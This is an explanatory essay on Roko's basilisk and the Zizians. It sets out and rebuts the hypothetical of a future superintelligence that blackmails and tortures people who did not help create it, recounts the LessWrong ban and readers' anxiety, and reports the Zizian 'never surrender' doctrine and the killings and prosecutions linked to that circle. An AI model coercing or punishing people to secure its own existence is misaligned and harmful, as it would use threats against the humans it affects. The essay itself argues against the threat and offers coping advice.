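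Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle in a 2014 explanation that LessWrong reproduces. He didn't consider it decisive, because theories that recommend cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma may also recommend carrying out a costly threat. But an AI might never reason this way about its past. A commenter quoted in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that an AI that starts with CDT may rewrite itself to make acausal deals, but only deals that begin after the rewrite. This fits Retro Blackmail, the earlier case in which a follower of CDT sees no point in committing itself against someone who has already copied its code. The post replies that an AI could gain by increasing the number of worlds in which it exists, but this would persuade only an AI that already thinks its present policy can affect whether it came to exist.

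**The AI would have no reason to carry out the threat.** Suppose it does reason this way. Let p be the chance that a person helps if the AI's real policy is to punish those who don't, and let p₀ be the chance that they help if its real policy is to leave everyone alone. Let g be the value of the help to the AI and c the cost of punishing one person. A policy of punishing is better for the AI only if

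(p − p₀) × g > (1 − p) × c

If Alice has read Bob's code and gives in to threats, p is 1 and p₀ is 0, so the threat is worth making. But nobody has read the code of a future superintelligence. Suppose 1,000 people hear Roko's argument and ten donate out of fear. They are reacting to a blog post, and they would donate whatever the AI was going to do. The AI gets the same ten donations whether or not it later punishes the other 990 people, so punishing them would use resources and gain it nothing.

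Only people's belief in a future punishment can make them more likely to help the AI, and the AI benefits from that belief without punishing anyone. This answers an objection that a reader raised in the comments on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a guide by the LessWrong moderator Raemon for people frightened by such ideas. The reader suggested that the AI might punish people because this slightly raises the chance that they help. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2014, when he wrote that an AI hoping to control people in this way would much rather have them believe in the threat than spend resources carrying it out. People could rule out such a bluff only if they knew a great deal about the AI. He thought that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed even if they tried.

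The 2026 post replies that a person doesn't have to understand the whole AI. The argument for punishing is short, and if it is sound, the AI will find it too, so the person and the AI are in a sense running the same computation. This is the best reply to Yudkowsky, because TDT does allow very different minds to share a computation. But it shows only that the AI might consider the argument, not that the AI would act on it. FairBot, the program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will, needs a proof of what its opponent will finally do. The AI's final decision would also depend on its goals, on other AIs and on considerations that no human has thought of. The post discusses several of these and says that it is hard to reach a confident conclusion about them.

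The post also treats people's continuing fear as evidence that the threat works. That fear shows that the story affects people, but the story would affect them just as much if no AI ever punished anyone. The post suggests, too, that the AI could save resources by punishing people in only a small fraction of possible worlds. But even a punishment that uses few resources isn't worth carrying out if the AI gains nothing from it.

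The threat could also backfire. If people could foresee that a certain kind of AI would torture them, many would try to stop anyone from building it, as Roko wanted to. In that case p is lower than p₀, and the AI does better by not being the kind that punishes.

**Ignoring the threat removes any reason to make it.** If threats wouldn't make you help the AI, p is zero and it gains nothing by threatening you. The earlier argument for refusing blackmail is stronger here than against most human blackmailers, because a superintelligence that could simulate you would presumably predict you well, and it would lose something by punishing you. An AI that punished people who were never going to give in would need a motive other than the one in Roko's argument.

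As LessWrong acknowledges, nobody has proved that agents following TDT or UDT would resist every kind of blackmail. But nobody has shown that they would give in either, and the AI would still need to predict people accurately to blackmail them.

It isn't too late for readers who thought about the idea for a long time before deciding to ignore it, though some fear it is. Raemon tells such readers, "You cannot actually hurt yourself in this way." Vaguely imagining a future AI, for however long, doesn't give you an accurate model of its decisions. You also don't need to have committed beforehand, because an AI that could predict you would predict what you end up doing. If you suspect you are already a simulation, you can still ignore the threat, and the AI would then learn from the simulation that threatening you doesn't work.

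**Other possible AIs might punish the opposite conduct.** One might punish people who helped its rival, and another might punish those who gave in to blackmail. Yudkowsky noted in the original discussion that imagining an opposing AI was just as reasonable as imagining Roko's. In 2020, Roko himself said that his argument had the same flaw as Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God to avoid the risk of hell but leaves out the other gods who might punish people for believing.

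Almost any AI would want to exist, so the worried reader thinks these possibilities don't balance. But each AI would want itself in particular to exist, and you don't know which one your help would bring about. Helping one may make another less likely. The science fiction writer Charles Stross adds that a superintelligence may emerge from a long series of self-improving programs, so people today would affect it only very indirectly. He compares blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

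The 2026 post suggests that the possible AIs could coordinate on a single policy of punishing humans who don't help. But they could equally agree not to extort anyone. Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes, thinks that civilisations unable to communicate would look for norms that most of them could accept, much as moral philosophers do. The post raises the concern that such norms might exclude humans, as human bargains exclude animals. Both ideas are speculative, so you can't use either to work out what a future AI would want you to do.

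The punishment requires further assumptions. If you have died, the AI has to reconstruct you from whatever records survive, and you have to regard that copy's suffering as your own. RationalWiki points out that adding conditions to a story can make it sound more convincing while making it less likely. As a hypothetical example, if an argument needs seven independent assumptions and each has a 10% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is one in ten million.

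### What if there is still a tiny chance?

A reader who doubts every step may still wonder whether a tiny chance of such a terrible outcome is worth acting on. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that it is. It gives the example of someone who assigns the threat a probability of 0.1%, ignores it, and is then tortured for millennia. It concludes that a rational person who has thought deeply about the basilisk would help speed up AI progress.

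Yudkowsky had described the general problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice its value tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer until he is promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. However small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for the low odds, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

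This reasoning is flawed, because it would let anyone take everything Pascal owns by promising a large enough reward. Some philosophers say a claim should become less believable as the promised reward grows, while others say there should be a limit to how much any outcome can count.

We can answer the worried reader without settling that dispute. Whether you should obey depends on how obeying would change your risk. If the chance that some AI punishes you for refusing is one in a billion, and the chance that some AI punishes you for obeying is two in a billion, refusing is safer. Making the punishment a million times worse multiplies the expected harm from both choices by a million, so refusing is still safer. If you can't tell which chance is larger, knowing how severe the punishment would be doesn't help you choose. But the sacrifices you would make to obey are certain, as is the time you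 would spend worrying.

The 2026 post rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging because a powerful AI may exist on this planet within a few decades. That is a fair difference, but it only makes it more likely that such an AI will exist, not that it would punish people for failing to help. An AI on the same planet might learn about you from records, but you still can't see how it will decide. The post gives no basis for its figure of 0.1%, and a number that someone picks while frightened is poor evidence of danger.

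Raemon's shorter answer is that you don't need to know whether acausal threats work on people. If they don't, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. If thinking about them could somehow make them work, the sensible response is to stop thinking about them.

### What happened on LessWrong

Roko mentioned in his post that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had had terrible nightmares about such punishments. Yudkowsky replied angrily, partly in capitals, and called Roko an idiot. He told readers not to think about superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail, though he doubted that anyone, including himself, knew enough to do so. He also said that the right response was to ignore all acausal blackmail. Within four hours, he had deleted the post and its comments, and he banned further discussion. A notice in their place said that the post had caused "actual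 psychological damage to at least some readers".

Roko left the site and deleted his other posts. A few months later, he returned briefly and wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas."

Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's scenario. He was shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would get people tortured for thinking about it, had promptly published it. Yudkowsky deleted the post because he feared that some unknown variant might work. He reasoned that nobody would benefit from reading about the idea, so even a small chance of harm was enough reason to remove it. This was an argument about information hazards, meaning information that can cause harm when it spreads. The name "basilisk" comes from a hazard of this kind in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which an image destroys the minds of people who see it.

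His explanation is broadly consistent with what he wrote in 2010, when he also said that ignoring such threats was the obvious answer. But his first comment said that the post "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things", so readers had good reason to think he took the danger seriously. He later called his outburst foolish and the removal of the post "a huge mistake".

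His argument left out the drawbacks of deleting the post. Deleting something many people have already seen draws attention to it (the Streisand effect). The ban also removed the comments that refuted Roko, so frightened readers had fewer places to find an answer. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* argues that the ban was a mistake whether or not a dangerous version of the argument seemed plausible. If one did, Yudkowsky should not have scolded Roko in public. If none did, banning the topic was a poor way to teach people to handle dangerous information carefully.

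A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki that people on LessWrong really believed in an idea too horrible to discuss. This became a separate article, which was the main source on the affair for several years. A 2014 MetaFilter thread, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, opened with a passage from it. The same year, *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it. In a LessWrong thread about the comic, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one user noted that RationalWiki's page was the top Google result and suggested that LessWrong publish its members' own views.

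LessWrong lifted its ban on discussing Roko's basilisk in October 2015, after about five years. A July 2026 blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, still used the basilisk and the ban to criticise Yudkowsky.

### How many people did it frighten?

Roko had mentioned nightmares in one unnamed person, and Yudkowsky didn't say in his notice how many people had suffered or how badly. According to one widely copied account, though, the post gave several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. LessWrong says reports that many of its users believed Roko's argument cite no evidence apart from the site's own moderation. Commenters at the time generally rejected the argument, and Gwern, a long-standing user, said only a few people seemed to take it very seriously.

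But the distress was real for some people. RationalWiki's editors received emails from LessWrong readers who wanted help coping with the idea. A 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong asked whether they had ever felt any anxiety about it:

| Answer | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No | 79.4% | 1,275 |
| Yes, but as someone who worries about everything | 11.8% | 189 |
| Yes, without that qualification | 8.8% | 142 |

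About one in five had felt some anxiety. People chose whether to take part, so the figures may not represent all readers. The question also didn't distinguish a passing worry from months of fear.

The fear has continued since the ban ended. In 2023, Raemon wrote that about once a month a new user came to LessWrong worried about the basilisk or something like it. One commenter on the guide had been thinking about such threats for about ten months and couldn't find a satisfactory way to let go. Raemon had quoted Critch to reassure readers, but the commenter said that one of Critch's points, that distant agents would reason about each other instead of running simulations, made the idea a bit scarier. The 2026 post shows that some people remain frightened even after reading the standard replies.

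Raemon thinks many of these readers are caught in a loop where each explanation leads them to look for an exception it didn't cover, so more arguments may prolong the anxiety. The guide suggests sleep, exercise, time with friends and something else interesting to think about. It also suggests asking a friend to take the worry seriously for one or two conversations, aiming to understand it well enough to move on. Raemon presents these suggestions as first guesses and had not seen anyone go from very worried to calm, but RationalWiki reports that others have worked through the fear and recovered.

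If the thoughts are persistent and intrusive, Raemon recommends seeing a therapist, or asking a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression. One commenter adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help with anxiety about it.

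## What did the people called Zizians take from the theory, and what happened?

Ziz LaSota, who studied computer engineering in Alaska, was among those distressed by Roko's basilisk. She wrote on her blog, Sinceriously, that she had spent a long time "suffering from Basilisks". Her critics say that she and some of her readers also concluded from TDT and its successors that one should never surrender to anyone.

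Between November 2022 and January 2025, six people died in four violent incidents that investigators or journalists have linked to people around LaSota. Prosecutors have brought charges over five of the deaths, but as of December 2026 nobody has stood trial for any of them. LaSota faces gun and trespassing charges, but no prosecutor has charged her over a death.

### Who counts as a Zizian?

The people linked to the deaths don't call themselves Zizians. An anonymous critic coined the name after a protest in 2019, and journalists took it up. The people it refers to say they have no clear leader and aren't a group, and LaSota has rejected both the name and the word "cult". Newspapers still use both. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, describes LaSota as the alleged leader of a "cultlike group".

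Part of the disagreement comes from the two meanings of "Zizian". The word can loosely mean anyone who has read the blog Sinceriously and broadly agrees with it, or more narrowly a member of a closely coordinated network that allegedly planned violent crimes. One reader who accepted the name said in a podcast that there was no such network, only people who read each other's blogs and argued on the same chat servers. A critic replied that she was a Zizian only in the loose sense and would not have known about the network.

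No court has decided whether a network existed. It would be unfair to suspect someone of a crime because they liked a blog, and a mistake to assume that the people now in jail hold the views a sympathetic reader attributes to LaSota.

### Never surrendering

LaSota's blog has gone offline, and the doctrine is now known largely through quotations and through people who opposed her. A pseudonymous critic, Mojave, in *The Zizians*, describes how she and her associates used decision theory. Mojave traces their conduct to FDT, while press accounts usually name TDT. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

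1. You choose strategies, not single acts, and other people treat you according to the strategy they expect you to follow.
2. Someone who tries to make you surrender does so because they expect it to work.
3. If you give in, you have chosen the strategy of a person who gives in. That strategy covers every situation in which someone might put pressure on you, so you have chosen to be coerced in all of them.
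4. If you fight bitterly whatever it costs you, coercing you becomes too expensive, and people won't try.

The first three steps resemble the Countess's reason for refusing the Baron, whose threat depends on how he expects her to respond. The doctrine goes further in its fourth step and in its scope. Mojave grants the reasoning is often valid, but says LaSota and her followers applied it in every situation without considering which side was stronger. In Mojave's view, someone who can't make a fight damaging enough to the other side will end up in jail or dead.

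Mojave connects two phrases with the doctrine, "nosell" and "collapse the timeline", without defining either. In professional wrestling, to no-sell a blow is to act as though it had no effect, so "nosell" presumably means showing a coercer that pressure does nothing. "Collapse the timeline" seems to mean making a possible future so bad for the other side that they never choose to bring it about. Both are attempts to influence what someone predicts you will do.

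This account comes from an opponent, Mojave, who wrote the site to warn people against joining LaSota, and it contains at least one apparent mistake. It describes her circle as followers of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, but another critic remembers LaSota writing explicitly that she was not one. However, the reader who defended LaSota in the podcast called the site a hit piece but said she disputed its framing, not its specific claims. The same reader denied that LaSota believed one should always escalate a conflict, but also spoke of rebels who were not supposed to surrender.

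LaSota's behaviour provides a little evidence. An acquaintance of another person in the story says that when police once came for LaSota, she closed her eyes, didn't respond and made them carry her out. He attributes this to her understanding of TDT. Her behaviour fits the meaning of "nosell", but many protesters who have never heard of decision theory also go limp when police arrest them.

### Good and "nongood" people

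A rule against surrendering leaves open what to fight about. LaSota decided that from her ethics, which owed little to decision theory. She thought animals matter about as much as people. In a post called "Net Negative", she described killing four ants in a bathtub because she wanted to shower before work. She called them people, while admitting she didn't know whether ants have feelings. She had considered skipping the shower, but concluded that smelling bad at work would do more harm than the four deaths, given how much she thought was at stake for the world.

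She also thought that each person has a "core", which holds their deepest values and chooses their strategy, and a "structure", which is everything they have built on top of it, such as skills and habits. In "Choices Made Long Ago", she wrote that her best guess was that core values are "hardly mutable at all". On this view, people who seem to change their values have only changed how they pursue them.

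According to Mojave, LaSota believed that each half of the brain has its own core, and that a core is either "good" or "nongood". A nongood core can act with full force only to protect itself or its offspring. Mojave gives these proportions:

| Type | Good cores | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Nongood | 0 | about 95% |
| Single good | 1 | about 5% |
| Double good | 2 | 0.25% |

(The figures don't quite fit together. If each core independently had a 5% chance of being good, 0.25% of people would have two good cores, but about 9.5% would have exactly one.)

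Mojave says that LaSota considered herself double good and told nearly everyone she recruited that they were single good, which gave her moral authority over them. Whether or not she used the theory that way, someone who believes that almost everyone has bad values and can't change them has little reason to try persuading people or compromising with them.

She once used the word "good" to mean a set of values outside any single person, and called herself a villain by that standard. In "My Journey to the Dark Side", a post that borrowed the language of the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*, she told readers to "Reject morality." Later she decided that "good" really meant her own values, and that she wouldn't let people who accepted meat-eating use the word to make her out to be the villain. Mojave lists other private terms, including "vampires" for her enemies and "zombies" for the unenlightened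 majority, and argues that this vocabulary made it hard to discuss her ideas without accepting her judgements.

### The basilisk and punishment

Mojave thinks that LaSota dealt with her fear of basilisks by trying to become one. This interpretation depends partly on a claim that Mojave admits LaSota never made in public: that people who had eaten meat should face "Nuremberg Trials" after superhuman AI arrives.

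Better evidence comes from a flyer that LaSota and her associates prepared for the 2019 protest. In it, they rejected the idea that the future will bring either extinction or utopia, and warned of a third possibility, an unjust power that would control everything and keep exploiting the weak. They declared that "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it". Mojave takes "those who would build it" to mean people working towards superhuman AI who aren't vegan, since an AI with ordinary human values might let animals go on suffering.

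If that reading is right, the flyer reverses Roko's argument, since it threatens people for helping to build the wrong AI rather than for failing to help. Like an ordinary threat, it was meant to be handed to the people it concerned. But those people could not check that "good" would ever be able to punish anyone, so they had no more reason to obey the flyer than to obey the basilisk.

### Rationalist Fleet

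LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to work on the risks of AI. She joined both the rationalist community, which had grown up around LessWrong, and the related effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Rents were high, and in 2017 she began recruiting people to live on boats, a project called Rationalist Fleet. The group bought an old tugboat and sailed it from Alaska to California, but couldn't keep up with the repairs and eventually abandoned it.

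In the same years LaSota fell out with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky had written his paper on TDT, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR, tried to keep LaSota out of one of its programmes because of LaSota's behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota.

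LaSota and her associates accused the two organisations of discriminating against transgender women and ignoring animal welfare. They also alleged that the institute had used donors' money to pay off a former staff member who had made accusations against its leaders. To someone who thinks that paying a blackmailer invites more blackmail, such a payment would have looked like both a misuse of money and a betrayal of TDT, which the institute had published. These claims remain LaSota's allegations.

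### The death of Maia Pasek

Maia Pasek, a rationalist who knew LaSota mostly through the internet, died by suicide in 2018. Mojave holds LaSota partly responsible and links the death to a sleep-deprivation practice in her circle, which LaSota later defended on her blog. Mojave bases the claim about LaSota's part on one unnamed informant, which is weak evidence for so serious a charge.

Pasek was interested in TDT before being in contact with LaSota. An acquaintance who hosted Pasek during that earlier period recalled that Pasek took the theory more seriously than perhaps anyone else he had talked to in depth. He said Pasek was vegan partly because of it and once argued that it could justify stealing in some cases where conventional morality would not, though he doubted that Pasek ever stole anything and said his memory was hazy. He also recognised the same thinking in a post Pasek wrote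 about suicide. His recollections show that some people tried to live by TDT independently of LaSota, but they don't establish why Pasek died, and suicide seldom has a single cause.

### The protest in 2019

In November 2019, LaSota and three others went in robes and masks to a retreat centre in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, where CFAR was about to hold a reunion for its workshop alumni. *My Journey to the Dark Side*, an attendee's account on LessWrong, says that the group chained a vehicle across the entrance road while a class of fifth graders was still on the site. Staff at the centre called the police, who responded as they would to a school shooting. The attendee was one of about a hundred people already driving there when they were warned by email to stay away, because police were searching for bombs and had a helicopter overhead.

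The protesters had no weapons, but a caller had led police to think they did. Mojave writes of five protesters, while news reports describe four. Police mistook a fifth person, a maintenance worker, for a protester with a hatchet and sent in a tactical team.

Police arrested LaSota, Emma Borhanian, Alexander Leatham and a fourth person. Mojave reports that the protesters screamed at the officers surrounding them and suggests that the doctrine of never surrendering played an important role, but acknowledges that this is speculation. Fear or anger could also explain the screaming.

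The protesters accused CFAR's employees of "swatting" them, or making a false report to get armed police sent to someone. According to the attendee, however, staff at the venue made the call. The four also sued Sonoma County in federal court, alleging wrongful arrest, excessive force, denial of medication, and mockery by officers for being transgender. The court dismissed the suit.

The arrests seem to have deeply affected the people involved. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) describes Leatham as a promising mathematics student whose life began to fall apart after that day. After the arrests, the break with the other rationalists also became final, and the anonymous warning appeared, giving LaSota's associates their name.

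The criminal case over the protest lasted more than six years. In 2026 the fourth protester pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges. No report links that person to any of the deaths, and they say they broke off contact with the others in 2022, before the first killing.

### The attack on Curtis Lind

Curtis Lind, a landlord who had kept a boat in the same harbour as the group, offered to let them live on a lot he owned in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco. They moved into trailers and converted trucks. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) cites documents indicating that LaSota lived there with Leatham and Borhanian. During the pandemic, some of the tenants allegedly stopped paying rent, and Lind sued for what they owed. After one of them allegedly showed him a knife, he began carrying a pistol.

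In August 2022, Borhanian reported that LaSota had drowned in a boating accident. LaSota was alive, and police contacted her while investigating what happened in Vallejo that November.

On 15 November 2022, Lind, who was 80, went to the lot to fix a water leak. VTDigger, a Vermont news site, reports the allegation that Leatham and another tenant, Suri Dao, lured him there. Lind said several people attacked him, stabbed him many times and ran a sword through him. He lost the sight in one eye. Lind fired his pistol, killing Borhanian, who was 31, and wounding Leatham.

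Prosecutors charged Dao and Leatham with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering their own friend, Borhanian. Although Lind fired the shot that killed her, prosecutors argue that the two were responsible for her death (Courthouse News, 2025). An account that circulated online claims instead that Lind was trying to kill his tenants and that they defended themselves. No jury has heard either account yet.

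### The deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko

Richard Zajko, 72, and his wife Rita, 69, lived in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, near Philadelphia. Police who went to check on them on 2 January 2023 found both dead from gunshot wounds. Investigators concluded, partly from a neighbour's doorbell camera, that the couple had died on 31 December.

That was the thirtieth birthday of their daughter, Michelle Zajko. She had begun talking to LaSota in 2022, and the two reportedly bonded over grief for Borhanian. In January 2023, police looking for the weapon searched a hotel in Philadelphia and found LaSota, whom many people still believed dead. They arrested her for disorderly conduct and interfering with an investigation. A court released her on bail, and she attended a hearing that August but missed one in December.

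No one was charged over the Zajkos' deaths until June 2026, more than three years later, when a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Michelle Zajko with two counts of first-degree murder. Keays (2026) reports in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* that she also faces other criminal charges. The district attorney said at a press conference that there was still no "smoking gun", according to Barmann (2026) in *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering*. The evidence may therefore be largely circumstantial. The authorities don't believe she acted alone, according to *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), a report by The Canadian Press. They have charged no one else with the murders.

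### January 2025

Lind survived the 2022 attack and was going to be an important witness against Dao and Leatham. On 17 January 2025, someone stabbed the 82-year-old to death outside his property in Vallejo. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist who had trained at Oxford. They allege that he killed Lind to stop him from testifying, Anna Bauman reported. Snyder pleaded not guilty to capital murder in March 2025.

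Three days after Lind's death, Border Patrol agents stopped a car carrying Ophelia Bauckholt and Teresa Youngblut on a motorway in Coventry, Vermont, a few miles from the Canadian border. Bauckholt was a German citizen who had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics and worked as a trader in New York. She had attended a CFAR event in 2019, and in the autumn of 2023 she cut off contact with her friends.

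Investigators had been watching the pair on and off for six days. A hotel employee had reported seeing them in black tactical clothing, one with a holstered gun. The pair had told agents they were in Vermont to buy property. The stated reason for the stop was an immigration check, because a government database listed Bauckholt's visa as expired, but the visa was still valid.

Prosecutors allege that Youngblut drew a handgun and fired at least twice, and that Bauckholt tried to draw one. At least one agent fired back. Bauckholt and David Maland, a 44-year-old agent, died, and Youngblut was wounded. Police found ammunition, night-vision equipment, walkie-talkies and used shooting targets in the car, along with phones wrapped in foil, apparently to prevent tracking. The reader who spoke in the podcast suggested that the two wore tactical gear because they thought it looked cool. That might explain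 the clothes but not the foil, which suggests that they were hiding from someone, though not that they were planning an attack.

Zajko allegedly bought guns that police found at the scene in Vermont, and Snyder and Youngblut appear to have applied for a marriage licence together. These links between the cases suggest that some of the people charged knew each other well, but they don't establish that anybody planned the four incidents together.

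Two of the six people who died, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were associates of LaSota who died while Lind or the agents were shooting at them and their companions. Some news reports are therefore misleading when they count all six deaths as murders, as Courthouse News did in reporting a trial date.

### The letter to Yudkowsky

Speaking to reporters by phone from jail, Snyder dictated a 1,500-word letter to Yudkowsky. In it, he said he had once been Yudkowsky's follower but no longer was. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

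His reason partly resembles the argument for refusing blackmail. If being charged with a killing can win people the attention of someone they admire or resent, a few may find that attractive, so it may be better to be known as someone who won't listen. The letter shows that at least one of the people charged had Yudkowsky's ideas in mind afterwards. But Snyder has pleaded not guilty, and a letter about whom he used to follow isn't a confession or a statement of motive.

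### The cases as of December 2026

| Who died | When | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian | 15 November 2022 | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham charged with murder, and with attempting to murder Lind |
| Richard and Rita Zajko | 31 December 2022 | Michelle Zajko charged with first-degree murder |
| Curtis Lind | 17 January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder charged with murder; pleaded not guilty |
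| David Maland | 20 January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut charged with murder; pleaded not guilty |
| Ophelia Bauckholt | 20 January 2025 | No charges reported |

The trial of Dao and Leatham, earlier set for October 2025, is due to begin in January 2027. In December 2025, a judge suspended the proceedings against Dao, who was medically unfit to stand trial (Courthouse News, *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns*, 2025).

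Federal prosecutors in Vermont have filed notice that they will seek the death penalty against Youngblut. A hearing in September 2026 on what evidence the two sides must share was the first in the case in more than a year. Snyder could also face the death penalty in California.

LaSota has been in custody since 16 February 2025, when a landowner in Frostburg, Maryland, found her trying to camp on his property, recognised her from the news and called the police. Zajko has also been in custody in Maryland since 2025. Both face state trespassing, gun and drug charges there. A federal grand jury also indicted LaSota for possessing firearms while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She pleaded not guilty.

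In March 2026, LaSota's lawyer asked the federal court to assess whether LaSota was fit to stand trial, saying that she couldn't follow the proceedings and had accused the judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. The judge ordered an evaluation. On 12 November 2026, Fenton reported that LaSota would represent herself. American courts allow this only for defendants who are competent to stand trial, so the judge has presumably found her competent.

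Some of those in custody have responded publicly to the accusations. In April 2025, Open Vallejo reported on a 20-page letter in which one detainee linked to the group professed innocence and disputed the news coverage.

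## Does the theory support never surrendering?

TDT and its successors recommend refusing a threat when the threatener predicts your policy well, threatens only people they expect to give in, and loses something by carrying the threat out. Under the doctrine Mojave attributes to LaSota, people must fight whoever makes the demand, whether or not these conditions hold. Many of the demands LaSota and her associates faced came from police, courts and a landlord, and the theory gives almost no support for fighting them.

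One general reason for doubt is that *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from Yudkowsky's own Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces FDT as a theory that "usually behaves similarly to CDT". Anyone who derives from FDT a drastic new way of dealing with everyday demands has probably added an assumption.

### Demands that don't depend on the person

When a tenant stops paying rent, the landlord sues because the rent is missing. A judge applies rules that cover every tenant, and officers enforce the judge's order. The Baron first works out whether the Countess would give in, but none of these people does that with the tenant. In TDT's diagrams, no arrow runs from the tenant's computation to the demand, so a policy of refusing doesn't prevent the demand and only adds the harm caused by refusing.

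This case lacks a prediction that depends on your policy. Officials do make forecasts about people, but mostly from things like a criminal record or a report of a weapon, which stay the same whatever decision theory the person follows. In the earlier example, even a threatener who studied each victim would have to be right more than 10/11 of the time for refusing to be the better policy.

Private quarrels come closer to the theory's cases. In a post about Rationalist Fleet, LaSota described a long conflict with a housemate. She thought she had "a deontological obligation not to let him profit by aggression", and considered wrecking his car's engine. A LessWrong commenter reads the passage as an example of retaliating even when it makes things worse, in the hope that a reputation for doing so will prevent such conflicts. That could deter a housemate, who knows the people he lives with. But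 by LaSota's account the aggression had already happened, so he either hadn't foreseen her reaction or hadn't been deterred by it. Her wording also casts doubt on the commenter's reading. A deontological obligation is a moral duty that holds whatever the consequences, and someone can feel one without any theory of prediction.

### Making coercion too costly

The doctrine's last step is that bitter resistance makes you not worth coercing. This works only if the other side does worse by coercing you than by giving up. Suppose getting a property back is worth $20,000 to a landlord and going to court costs him $5,000. The tenant would have to add more than $15,000 to the landlord's costs before the landlord did better by dropping the case. If the tenant barricades the door, the police bear much of the extra cost, so the landlord has little reason to care about it.

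The police also have reason to persist because other people are watching. Say an arrest is worth $10,000 to a city, and backing down would encourage 50 other people to fight off arrests worth the same amount. The city should then be willing to spend up to $510,000 to complete the first arrest. This is the Countess's argument with the state in her position. A resister is in effect threatening that both sides will get hurt unless the city backs off, and the city does better by being known to refuse. When both sides can use the same argument, the stronger side will usually win the fight, which is why Mojave objects that the doctrine ignores power differences.

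Weak people can sometimes shift the balance of power by acting together. A landlord can evict one tenant more easily than two hundred who withhold rent at once. But a rent strike works because people organise it openly and the landlord sees it, so a follower of CDT can also have reason to join. Nor does a rent strike need violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay calling for an international ban on building superintelligent AI, Yudkowsky writes that civil movements with nonviolent doctrines more often reach their goals, because factions that abandon their morals lose the sympathy of the public and politicians.

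### Are rent and arrest blackmail?

A claim for rent is not blackmail under most of the proposed baselines. If the debt is valid, the tenant ought to pay it. Under Elhauge's test, an eviction is a warning rather than a contrived threat if the landlord would want a non-paying tenant out even when the prospect of eviction couldn't help him collect money. The exception is the baseline of doing nothing, since eviction requires action, but under that baseline a guard who stops a shoplifter is also making a threat.

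Arrest is a harder case, because governments punish people partly to deter others. Yudkowsky's essay distinguishes lawful force from banditry. In a well-run state, he writes, force is "predictable and avoidable", so people can learn the rules, pay their taxes and avoid being shot. He grants that laws can be terribly unjust, as when a peasant has to hand over two-thirds of the harvest. But he thinks it matters to people under unjust laws that they can avoid violence by obeying.

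He doesn't derive this from decision theory, and on its own it doesn't separate law from blackmail, since a victim can usually avoid the blackmailer's harm by paying. Someone deciding what to do can better distinguish the two by how the other side treats people who comply. A blackmailer who learns that you pay has a reason to come back. A tax office doesn't normally raise your bill because you paid the last one, so a reputation for paying taxes doesn't attract demands that a refuser would escape. Some corrupt officials do behave like blackmailers, and the argument for refusing may apply to them if they also meet the other conditions.

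### Choosing for every situation at once

A policy can prescribe different acts in different situations, so someone who gives in once has not necessarily chosen the strategy of a person who gives in everywhere, contrary to Mojave's account. For example, a single policy could be "Open the door to an officer with a warrant, and refuse a stranger who threatens to publish my secrets." A blackmailer who accurately predicts how a follower of this policy behaves will expect a refusal and look for another target, even if the follower has gone quietly with the police many times.

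FDT's rule allows this because it treats what the agent observes as an input to its decision function. Some inputs, like the colour of the walls in Newcomb's problem, hardly matter. But a sensible function will return different answers for a bailiff and a blackmailer, because it matters who is making the demand, how they chose you and how much stronger they are. People who hear that you gave way to one may guess that you would give way to the other, but that is an ordinary effect on your reputation, which a follower of CDT would also consider.

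The doctrine seems more plausible if your choice also settles what many similar people will do. That requires the others to run the same computation, and a general resemblance isn't enough. Few people facing arrest ask what TDT recommends. In a city where police arrest 10,000 people a year, five who reasoned exactly alike would make up 0.05% of those arrested. If all five fought, the police would have no reason to change how they treat anyone, and the five would suffer the consequences.

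### Vowing to punish

In Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, refusing blackmail means not sending the money. Fighting bitterly whatever the consequences goes further, because it adds harm to both sides in order to change what the other side does, which is the Baron's tactic. "Collapse the timeline" is the same kind of move if it means making a possible future unbearable for the other side.

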